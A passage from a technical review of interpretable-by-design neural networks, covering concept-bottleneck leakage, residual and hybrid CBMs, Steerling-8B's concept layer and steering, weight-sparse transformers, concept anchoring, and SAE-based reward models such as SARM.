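which is how much all the representations together add to the true concepts. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's representations, then compare the losses. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell as it should, although it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

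Parisini and colleagues also looked at what causes leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tested, and putting too little weight on the concepts during training also increased it. Using a linear label predictor on a nonlinear task increased it in seven of nine cases. A linear predictor has readable weights, but if it is too simple for the task, training can push the missing calculation into the concept scores, where nobody can read it.

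### The accuracy lost when leakage is removed

Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal CBM makes each score predictable from its concept alone. During training it adds a penalty proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the score for concept $j$ before conversion to a probability, and $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Crows and ravens would then have the same target for "black wings". The method also adds random noise to each score, which makes a gap as small as the one between 0.83 and 0.80 hard to use. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strictly the model has to follow the rule.

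| Data | Ordinary network | Ordinary CBM | Minimal CBM, low $\gamma$ | Minimal CBM, high $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 100% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Objects (Shapes3D) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

This is close to a like-for-like comparison, and the ordinary CBM appears to lose almost no accuracy by being legible on any of the five datasets. With a strict penalty, accuracy is lower than the ordinary CBM's by 70 to 75 points on the two object datasets and by 2 to 4 points on the other three. The object tasks are deliberately extreme, because their concepts provide so little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a defect, since it means the model relies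 less on unlabelled information.

The smaller losses are harder to interpret. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as how much the scores reveal about attributes left off the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On CIFAR-10, the strict penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% of the uncertainty about those attributes, so the 3-point loss probably understates how much accuracy depends on leakage. On the bird and animal datasets, the penalty also lowered concept accuracy by half a point, which may explain part of the loss there.

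The measure also misses some leakage. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5% without lowering accuracy. Since the concepts hardly help with predicting shape, the scores must still have carried information about the shape itself.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Some leakage is benign, because some models can use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

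The claim about incomplete lists is mostly right, because nobody can foresee every concept a task needs. But some lists are nearly complete, such as the radiologists' concepts for grading knees and perhaps Gong and colleagues' automatic ones. Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task isn't suitable for a concept-based model with the data at hand.

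A strict bottleneck loses information when concepts are missing, as the mathematics in the previous section shows, though the loss of accuracy can be small. On the incomplete version of CUB, which has 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent CBM was far less accurate than the hybrid CBM, which has 500 unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes, citing user studies, that users will rarely accept lower accuracy in return for interpretability. That assumption may not hold where someone is accountable for each decision.

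The most original part of the argument is about corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $X$ is the input, $R$ is all the residuals together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Sufficiency, on the left, means the residuals hold everything useful in the input that the concepts leave out. Localisation, on the right, means whatever a concept adds to the prediction stays in the part that users can correct.

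To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training, which is the model's error on the task after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right].$$

The model then has to be accurate when concept values have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this should produce localisation because training favours simple solutions, and it is simpler to use the corrected value where it already is than to store a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

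On incomplete CUB, large hybrid CBMs and several other leaky models trained without the intervention loss didn't become more accurate as users corrected more concepts. Adding the loss made the hybrid improve steadily with corrections, and after several of them it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. It also predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar patterns on four other tasks. On CUB with its full list of concepts, even the models that hadn't improved with corrections before responded to them. So leakage doesn't necessarily prevent people from controlling a model through its concepts.

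But a unit's response to corrections is weaker evidence of its meaning than it may seem, because a unit can apparently be useful for control and still be a mediocre indicator of what is in the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga also took 22 units from an ordinary network, never trained them to predict concepts, and applied the intervention loss to them as if they were concepts. The network became responsive to corrections. Given one picture with a concept and one without, the matching unit scored the picture with the concept higher about 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for the independent CBM's scores.

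### Whether a reader can reconstruct the decision

The main objection to calling such leakage benign is that a reader can no longer work out from the concepts how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, leaky or not, and that partial explanations are still useful.

That reply seems to confuse explaining a bird's true species with explaining the model's answer. If the concept list is incomplete, no set of concept values can explain why a particular bird really is a raven. But a reader can still recompute the answer of a strict CBM with a linear label predictor exactly, right or wrong, from the concept values and weights. To do the same for a hybrid, the reader would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

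Espinosa Zarlenga compares the label predictors by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the independent CBM. On average, the two models share 4.31 of the five, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points and 2.01 for a hybrid trained without the intervention loss. The well-trained hybrid therefore uses the named concepts in much the same way as a strict model. However, this comparison leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller weights, which must be considerable. The hybrid is right about 26 percentage points more often, so the two models must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs.

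Corrections may also stop working on data unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate, and cites their own earlier work, in which leakage made interventions less effective on such data. The defence of benign leakage doesn't address the concern, and treats reliance on accidental patterns as a general problem with neural networks. The problem is arguably worse in a leaky CBM, because the user can correct every named concept but can't repair the unlabelled numbers if unfamiliar data distort them. A strict CBM can also get concepts wrong in unfamiliar pictures, but the user can correct all of them.

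### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss measures how a model performs after every concept has been corrected, but a real user might check only three concepts out of fifty. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a few accurate corrections can make a prediction worse.

The paper first proves, with a small example, that sufficiency and localisation don't prevent harm. In the example, the right answer is $Y = C + bU$, where $b = 3$, $C is a named concept, $U$ is a missing one, and both concepts are 0 or 1. The model has one unlabelled number $Z$, which is 1 if $U$ differs from the *predicted* value of $C$ and 0 if they match. The label predictor can therefore recover $U$ from $Z$ and the predicted value of $C$.

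Suppose $C$ and $U$ are both 1, so the correct label is 4, but the encoder predicts 0 for $C$. Then $Z$ is 1. The label predictor correctly infers that $U$ is 1 and outputs $0 + 3 = 3$, which is off by 1. A user now corrects $C$ to 1. $Z$ doesn't change, so the label predictor infers that $U$ differs from 1 and is therefore 0. It outputs 1, which is off by 3. The true correction has raised the squared error from 1 to 9, and a larger $b$ can make the increase in error arbitrarily large. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency holds almost exactly if the encoder rarely makes mistakes.

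The theorem weakens the original argument less than it seems to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections by themselves, because the label predictor matters too. The intervention loss would also penalise this model heavily, since the error appears as soon as the concept is correct. The more important question is whether partial corrections do harm in models trained with that loss.

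Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list they trained hybrid CBMs with 32 unlabelled numbers, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average log loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the log loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the log loss rose above its starting value at some point.

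That percentage exaggerates the problem, because it counts any rise in loss above 0.00000001. The largest rise averaged 0.0054, roughly the effect of lowering the model's probability for the right species from 80% to 79.6% on every photograph. Verghese and colleagues measured this harm as loss, not accuracy, so their result doesn't show that users would get more wrong answers. An average can also hide larger damage to individual photographs. The small benefit of full correction may be more worrying, since it suggests that the named concepts gave users very little control over these models.

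In other experiments, corrections did lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues report that ordinary CBMs can make more mistakes after users correct several concepts. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test with nine animal concepts, some jointly trained CBMs started out more accurate than independent ones, but corrections then lowered their accuracy because each one overwrote a score that also carried leaked information.

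Corrections did harm more often in Verghese and colleagues' models when the concept list left out more of the relevant information. They attribute this to corrections creating combinations of concepts and unlabelled numbers that never occurred in training. The same thing can happen with a complete list if a user corrects one concept but not others that normally go with it.

Their remedy is to train on partial corrections as well. At each step they pick a random set $S$ of concepts to correct, then correct one more concept $i$, and penalise any increase in the loss $\ell$:

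$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right].$$

Adding this to the intervention loss reduced the largest rise on CUB from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. The concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in models trained with neither loss.

### Keeping the unlabelled part separate

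A residual CBM gives the missing information its own channel, so it has less reason to hide in the concept scores. The hybrid CBMs above already do this, but a correction leaves their residual unchanged, which is what caused the trouble in the $C$ and $U$ example. Marcou and colleagues let the correction change the residual too. Their model learns how concept scores and residual numbers vary together, treating them as jointly normal. For one concept and one residual number, correcting the concept score from $\mu_c$ to $z$ moves the expected residual from $\mu_r$ to

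$$\mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(z - \mu_c),$$

where $\sigma_{rc}$ is their covariance and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the concept score. If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept score by 4 raises the residual by 2.

The first two rows of their results below are close to a like-for-like test of what the unlabelled channel adds. Both use the same kind of model, but only the second has the 20 residual numbers. The third row adds the intervention loss.

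| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts only | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| With residual | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| With residual and intervention loss | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

Keeping only the named concepts lowers accuracy by less than one point with the full lists, but by about 15 points on the birds and 23 on the animals with the short lists. This drop can't be measured in a leaky CBM that has no separate channel, because nobody can remove the hidden part of a score and keep the rest.

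The model with 22 bird concepts also responds well to corrections, exceeding 90% accuracy once users correct all 22 concepts. Some of that gain probably comes from the species-level labels, because with them a correction can give the model information that isn't visible in the picture. Verghese and colleagues used separate labels for each photograph, which may be one reason corrections helped so little in their experiment.

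Without training to prevent it, a model can come to rely on the separate channel instead of the concepts. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 numbers and left out the intervention loss, correcting concepts had almost no effect on accuracy. The concept predictions were about as good as before, so a user would have seen a list of plausible concepts that had hardly any influence on the answer. With the intervention loss, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the smaller one. The residual numbers have no names in either version, although the learned covariances show which of them tend to change with which concepts.

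## Language models trained to work through named concepts

SAE features come from models that weren't trained to keep concepts separate, which may partly explain why the features are weak at steering. A language model trained with named concepts from the start might lose less effectiveness. A bird classifier can manage with about a hundred concepts, but a model that writes text has to handle grammar, punctuation and every subject people write about. Both text-writing models below keep an unlabelled path alongside their named concepts, as the hybrid CBMs in the previous section do, so that path may account for much of their good performance.

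### Classifying text and writing it

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one model that classifies text and another that writes it. For the classifier, the researchers asked ChatGPT for concepts that go with each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A separate model scored how closely each training text matched each concept. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict those scores, and a sparse linear layer turned the predicted scores into a class. The table compares this classifier with the same RoBERTa model fine-tuned without concepts.

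| Data | No concepts | Concepts | Concepts, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

In this like-for-like comparison, legibility lowers the score by 1 to 5 points without the correction and by almost nothing with it. However, the correction sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the right answer. A positive review that also complained about the price would get zero for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative class. The corrected scores therefore reflect the answer as well as the concept, much as the species-level labels did for the bird photographs. Human raters scored the match between concepts and texts at 4.12 out of 5 on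 average, but they saw only the texts that activated each concept most strongly, where this problem is least likely to show.

The concepts do control the classifier's output. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and another model classified 79% of those reviews as describing something overpriced.

For the text-generating model, Sun and colleagues added a layer of named concepts to Llama 3 8B, with an unlabelled layer alongside it. The concepts were just the classes in each dataset, such as sport and business for news. At first the model relied so heavily on the unlabelled layer that raising a concept's value often had little effect. They then trained a small classifier to detect the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier no more accurate than chance. This raised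 the share of news texts on the chosen topic from 52% to 85%, and the share of encyclopedia texts from 21% to 76%.

Sun and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a second language model. The concept model's perplexity was higher than an ordinary fine-tuned Llama's on three of the four datasets, including Yelp reviews (13.0 against 6.6) and news (18.3 against 12.5). The researchers call the results similar, because garbled text can score around 500. The text is probably still grammatical, but perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp, which is poor support for the view that the concepts don't reduce fluency. The researchers tried no other way of steering Llama, so the experiment can't show whether legible steering was less effective than unrestricted steering.

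### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, far more than any model discussed so far. Guide Labs announced its release in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and the company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes its design and training. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, not strictly from left to right.

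The concept list came from the training text. A language model tagged millions of short passages, software grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into concepts, and a trained labeller then marked 11 billion passages with those concepts. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept in the training text. They gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The test covered 34 concepts and did not measure how well the names describe what the concepts do inside the model.

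At each position, the main network produces an activation $h$. An ordinary language model computes the score of each possible token $y$ directly from $h$, by multiplying it by a set of weights $W_y$. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon .$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of known concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction that the model has learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names when training ends. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the token's score splits in the same way:

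$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "tenant" has a score of 6, of which 2.5 comes from known concepts, 2 from unknown ones and 1.5 from the residual. If the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" contributes 1.5 of the 2.5, removing it while holding everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 4.5.

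Training minimises the sum of four losses. The language loss penalises wrong guesses at masked tokens. The concept loss penalises wrong predictions of which concepts a passage contains. Its labels apply to whole passages, so training combines the strengths $k_t$ at individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears somewhere,

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

Strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 give $1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A reconstruction loss shrinks the residual by training the unknown concepts to supply whatever the correctly labelled known concepts leave out. An independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

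Training also replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones part of the time, to limit leakage. To test the effect of this replacement, the Guide Labs team phased it out early in training a smaller model. Language performance didn't change. A judge model also rated how well the tokens each concept made more likely matched the concept's name. But this rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the replacement continued. Steerling-8B scored 3.77.

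### The cost of adding the concept layer

The Guide Labs team trained models with and without the concept layer on the same data, using both the diffusion design and an ordinary left-to-right one. This is a like-for-like comparison, and the best evidence on whether the cost grows with scale. For each computing budget $C$, the study estimates the model size $P^*$ that gives the lowest loss $L^*$, then fits

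$$L^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad P^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha_P}.$$

A separate fit estimates the loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Model | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.857 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.658 |
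| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.503 | 1.942 |

According to these fits, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 13% for the plain left-to-right model and about 15% for its counterpart with concepts. For the diffusion models, the reductions are about 11% and 15%. The team describes the effect on the exponents as a "small, fixed" offset for each design. Taken at face value, the loss exponents imply that the models with concepts catch up as compute grows, which is better than a fixed offset.

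The team points out that much of the catching up may be an artefact. The concept list is the same length for every model, so the concept layer accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a large disadvantage that shrinks with size, which makes their improvement look steeper than it would otherwise be. It may also explain why the loss floors are about 0.7 lower with concepts, a gap that would eventually give those models an implausibly large advantage. The size exponents are even less informative, because adding concepts raises one and lowers the other, and the paper's appendix gives the latter as 0.503 in a table but 0.686 in the text.

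The compute budgets of the plain models and those with concepts overlap across only a factor of ten, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The plain models used from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and those with concepts used from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, about 250 times as much as the largest of these models, and has no plain counterpart. The fit from the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a fairly good forecast, but it doesn't show what an 8B model without concepts would have achieved.

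The evidence suggests that the performance penalty doesn't grow with compute, at least over a tenfold range and with a fixed list of concepts. This may not hold for a longer list. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, but each known concept in Steerling-8B takes two sets of 4,096 parameters. A million concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, unless the developers compressed them.

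The team also compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each of which used 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for the other six, which is about 11% lower in relative terms. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the training data, compute and basic design also differ. Steerling-8B beats two older models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, only because of the two mathematics tests, and its final stage of training used extra mathematical text. On the other five tests it averages 61.8%, while both older models average about 64%. Some of its weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell during the second half of the main training run, which the team attributes to masking too many tokens.

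### How much passes through named concepts

The residual is defined as everything the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original $h$. The concept layer therefore doesn't restrict what the finished model can compute while the residual is in place. Training pushes the model to use its concepts, partly by switching the residual off at random, but the model can still use information outside them. The matched comparison measures how much performance is lost by training a model whose predictions can be split in this way. Confining the model to named concepts would be a much stricter requirement.

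The Guide Labs team tested a step in that direction by removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model's language loss was clearly worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible of four endings, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing. This version still had all its unknown concepts, and removing those too would presumably reduce performance further.

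For Steerling-8B, the team reports that 87.6% of the prediction passes through concepts. The measure is

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|},$$

where each term is that part's contribution to the token's score. The remaining 12.4% is residual. But only the known concepts are legible from the start, and the figure doesn't separate them from the unknown ones. Contributions of 5, 2 and 1 give 87.5%, and so do contributions of 1, 6 and 1. Named concepts supply most of the score in one case and an eighth of it in the other. Without the separate figure, nobody can tell which is closer to Steerling-8B. At each position the finished model uses at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones, though a count doesn't show how much each contributes.

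People can name some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one that covers the word "you" in six languages. Naming them this way is much like labelling SAE features, and the labels need the same checks.

An outside commentary, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection is partly right. Each concept does affect the token's score, because its contribution is a term in the sum. But the concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the main network, so it may describe a result that those layers have already reached in some other way. Guide Labs accepts a similar limit and doesn't claim that people can understand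 the whole model.

### Steering through the concept layer

To amplify a concept in Steerling-8B, an engineer scales its direction to unit length, $e_c = K_c / \lVert K_c\rVert$, and adds it to the activations at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y e_c^{\top} W_y}.$$

The same $\gamma$ would affect some concepts more than others, so the formula sets $\gamma$ for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is $\tau$. Otherwise, the method is ordinary vector steering with a direction named before training.

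Suppression uses a negative $\gamma$ and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours. Simply subtracting the concept's effect from every token would backfire, because it would raise the tokens that the concept normally discourages. For a concept about publishing, this promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The engineer therefore lowers each token $y$'s score by

$$s \cdot \max(0,\; e_c^{\top} W_y),$$

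where $s$ sets the strength, and leaves the discouraged tokens alone.

The Guide Labs team tested amplification on 72 random concepts. A judge model gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the concept and one for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
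| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text more. About a third of the concepts didn't activate at any strength, apparently because training had never included added directions. The further training included short phases that taught the model to respond to them. In a smaller matched test, these phases raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results nearly unchanged, so training a model to respond to its concepts seems to do little harm to its general performance.

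The final steering score almost equals the prompting score, but the team reports no prompting result for the further-trained model. Prompting may also have been a weak baseline, since this version of Steerling-8B was not trained to follow instructions. Averaging the ratings before taking their harmonic mean hides failures on individual texts. When the team calculated the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, the final steering score fell from 1.148 to 0.963.

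Nguyen (2026) ran a larger test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, using 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the overall score from 0.029 to 0.997 and kept 84% of the original text quality, but Nguyen compared it only with unsteered text. Neither test includes an unrestricted vector trained in the same model, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, legibility makes steering Steerling-8B less effective.

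Guide Labs ran all of these tests itself, and its business is building models of this kind, as its co-founder and chief executive explains in *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024). The results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, and several are unflattering, but an outside group would probably want to run the missing comparisons first.

### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the calculation itself readable. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part connected to few others. After training, people still had to work out what the parts did.

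Gao and colleagues measured legibility with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same language loss. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One of its neurons detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the string.

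Understanding a circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. One model judges how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal, and both this model and ordinary models of similar ability did choose the wrong closing brackets for long lists.

The drawback of legibility depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser worsened its language loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its loss and its legibility. When models are compared at equal loss, the drawback appears in size and compute rather than performance. Gao and colleagues call sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had trouble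 keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Circuit size is only a proxy for legibility, and a researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for a separate explanation of each weight. It reports finding one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in an ordinary model.

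### Reserving a direction for one concept

Developers who want to control only a few behaviours may not need to name every concept. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a way to decide before training where a chosen concept will be represented. Extra loss terms pull labelled examples of the concept towards a fixed direction and leave the network free to arrange everything else.

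The test network was tiny. It compressed colours into four or five numbers and rebuilt them, and the chosen concept was "red". About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to anchor it. To suppress red, the researchers removed the part of each activation $x$ that lay along the red direction $d$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d .$$

Every activation has length 1, so the squared size of the change is $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the colour and red. Damage should therefore be greatest for red, moderate for orange and absent for colours at right angles to red. Researchers can rarely calculate an intervention's side effects in advance like this. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports that this rule explained 99% of the variation in error between colours.

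Permanently deleting the weights for the red direction was harder because it also damaged cyan. The network had used that direction for other colours too. The researchers fixed this by pushing every colour away from the direction early in training and then letting red settle there. Deleting the weights then removed red and left cyan intact.

The researchers didn't compare the interventions with the best ones available in an unanchored network, so the experiment doesn't measure any loss of effectiveness from making them legible. They say that anchoring needed longer training and that using many anchors at once might begin to hurt performance. They haven't yet tried the method in a language model, where information about a concept could bypass the reserved direction.

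## Reward models built from a few named features

Developers can also make the reward model used in a language model's training readable, rather than intervening on the language model's internals. Some reward models compute their scores from SAE features, and others from criteria written in words. Their designers often report that readability leaves effectiveness unchanged or even improves it, but few of them ran the comparison that would show this. The like-for-like results that exist suggest that effectiveness barely drops when the inputs to the score are hard to read, and drops more when the labels accurately describe those inputs.

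### From pairs of answers to one score

To build an ordinary reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally scores possible next tokens, with one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. They train it on pairs of replies in which somebody preferred $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability of that choice:

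$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)}}.$$

Suppose an email assistant's polite draft scores 2.0 and its curt draft scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the polite draft an 82% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose the polite draft and 1.70 if they chose the curt one. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

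Several of the readable versions are called "sparse" because each score depends on few features. In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward usually means something else: one that arrives rarely, perhaps only at the end of a game.

### SARM: a weighted sum of SAE features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM from Llama 3 models. They first trained an SAE on activations from halfway through the network, using only the last token of each sentence in the hope of capturing broad meaning instead of individual words. Then they removed all the layers above that point and attached the SAE's encoder. The reward is a weighted sum of the feature strengths $z_i$:

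$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

They froze the encoder and trained the weights $w_i$, along with the remaining layers below, on about 80,000 preference pairs. Training gave a negative weight to a feature described as "harmful actions and advice" and a positive weight to one described as "ethical considerations".

SARM doesn't use the SAE's decoder, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct never reaches the score. Every part of the reward therefore comes from a feature, whereas Steerling-8B keeps a residual. But the layers below the encoder can still learn to encode extra information in the feature strengths, much as the encoder does in a leaky concept bottleneck.

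The table shows results on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models give higher scores to better answers. One of its six parts, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers. The last column gives the average score on the other five parts.

| Reward model | Overall | Ties | Other five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, 4B | 73.6 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SARM, SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
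| SARM, random layer in place of the SAE encoder | 68.4 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't reduce quality, but they didn't train the same network without the SAE, so they have no direct comparison. The nearest substitute for that baseline is Skywork-Llama-8B. Zhang and colleagues list an 8B Llama 3.1 model as SARM's starting point, and Skywork also produced SARM's preference data. However, Skywork's model uses the whole network and a different training recipe. SARM leads it by 1.8 points overall, but only 0.7 points without Ties. According to the developers' page, *SARM*, the model ranked 18th on the benchmark's leaderboard in December 2025, so its lead in the paper depends on which models the paper included.

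The random-layer control shows that training the SAE beforehand adds about 5 points, but the SAE was trained on about a billion tokens of text that the random layer didn't get. A fairer control, which is missing, would attach an ordinary scoring layer to the same middle layer of Llama and train it on the same pairs. The random layer's 68.4 also shows that a network can score answers fairly well through units that had no meaning when training began.

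SARM is harder to read than the word "sparse" suggests. The number of active features is 3/64 of the activation's length, so the 8B network uses 192 of about 65,000 features for each reply. In a longer version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of active features in a smaller SARM, which scored 62.0 with 48 features and 62.9 with 240. Using far fewer features therefore lowered the score by less than a point, at least among these SAE versions, but even 48 features are a lot to check for one reply.

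The labels are also untested. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature, and Zhang and colleagues do not report having people check them. One of the three example passages for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask more questions. The researchers acknowledge that some features may not match concepts people care about.

They did test the feature most associated with safe answers, by multiplying its weight by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed. So changing one weight can have a narrow, predictable effect. But they picked this feature by its activity on safety data, so the test doesn't show that someone choosing by label would have found it.

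### SparseRM: 256 directions and a small network

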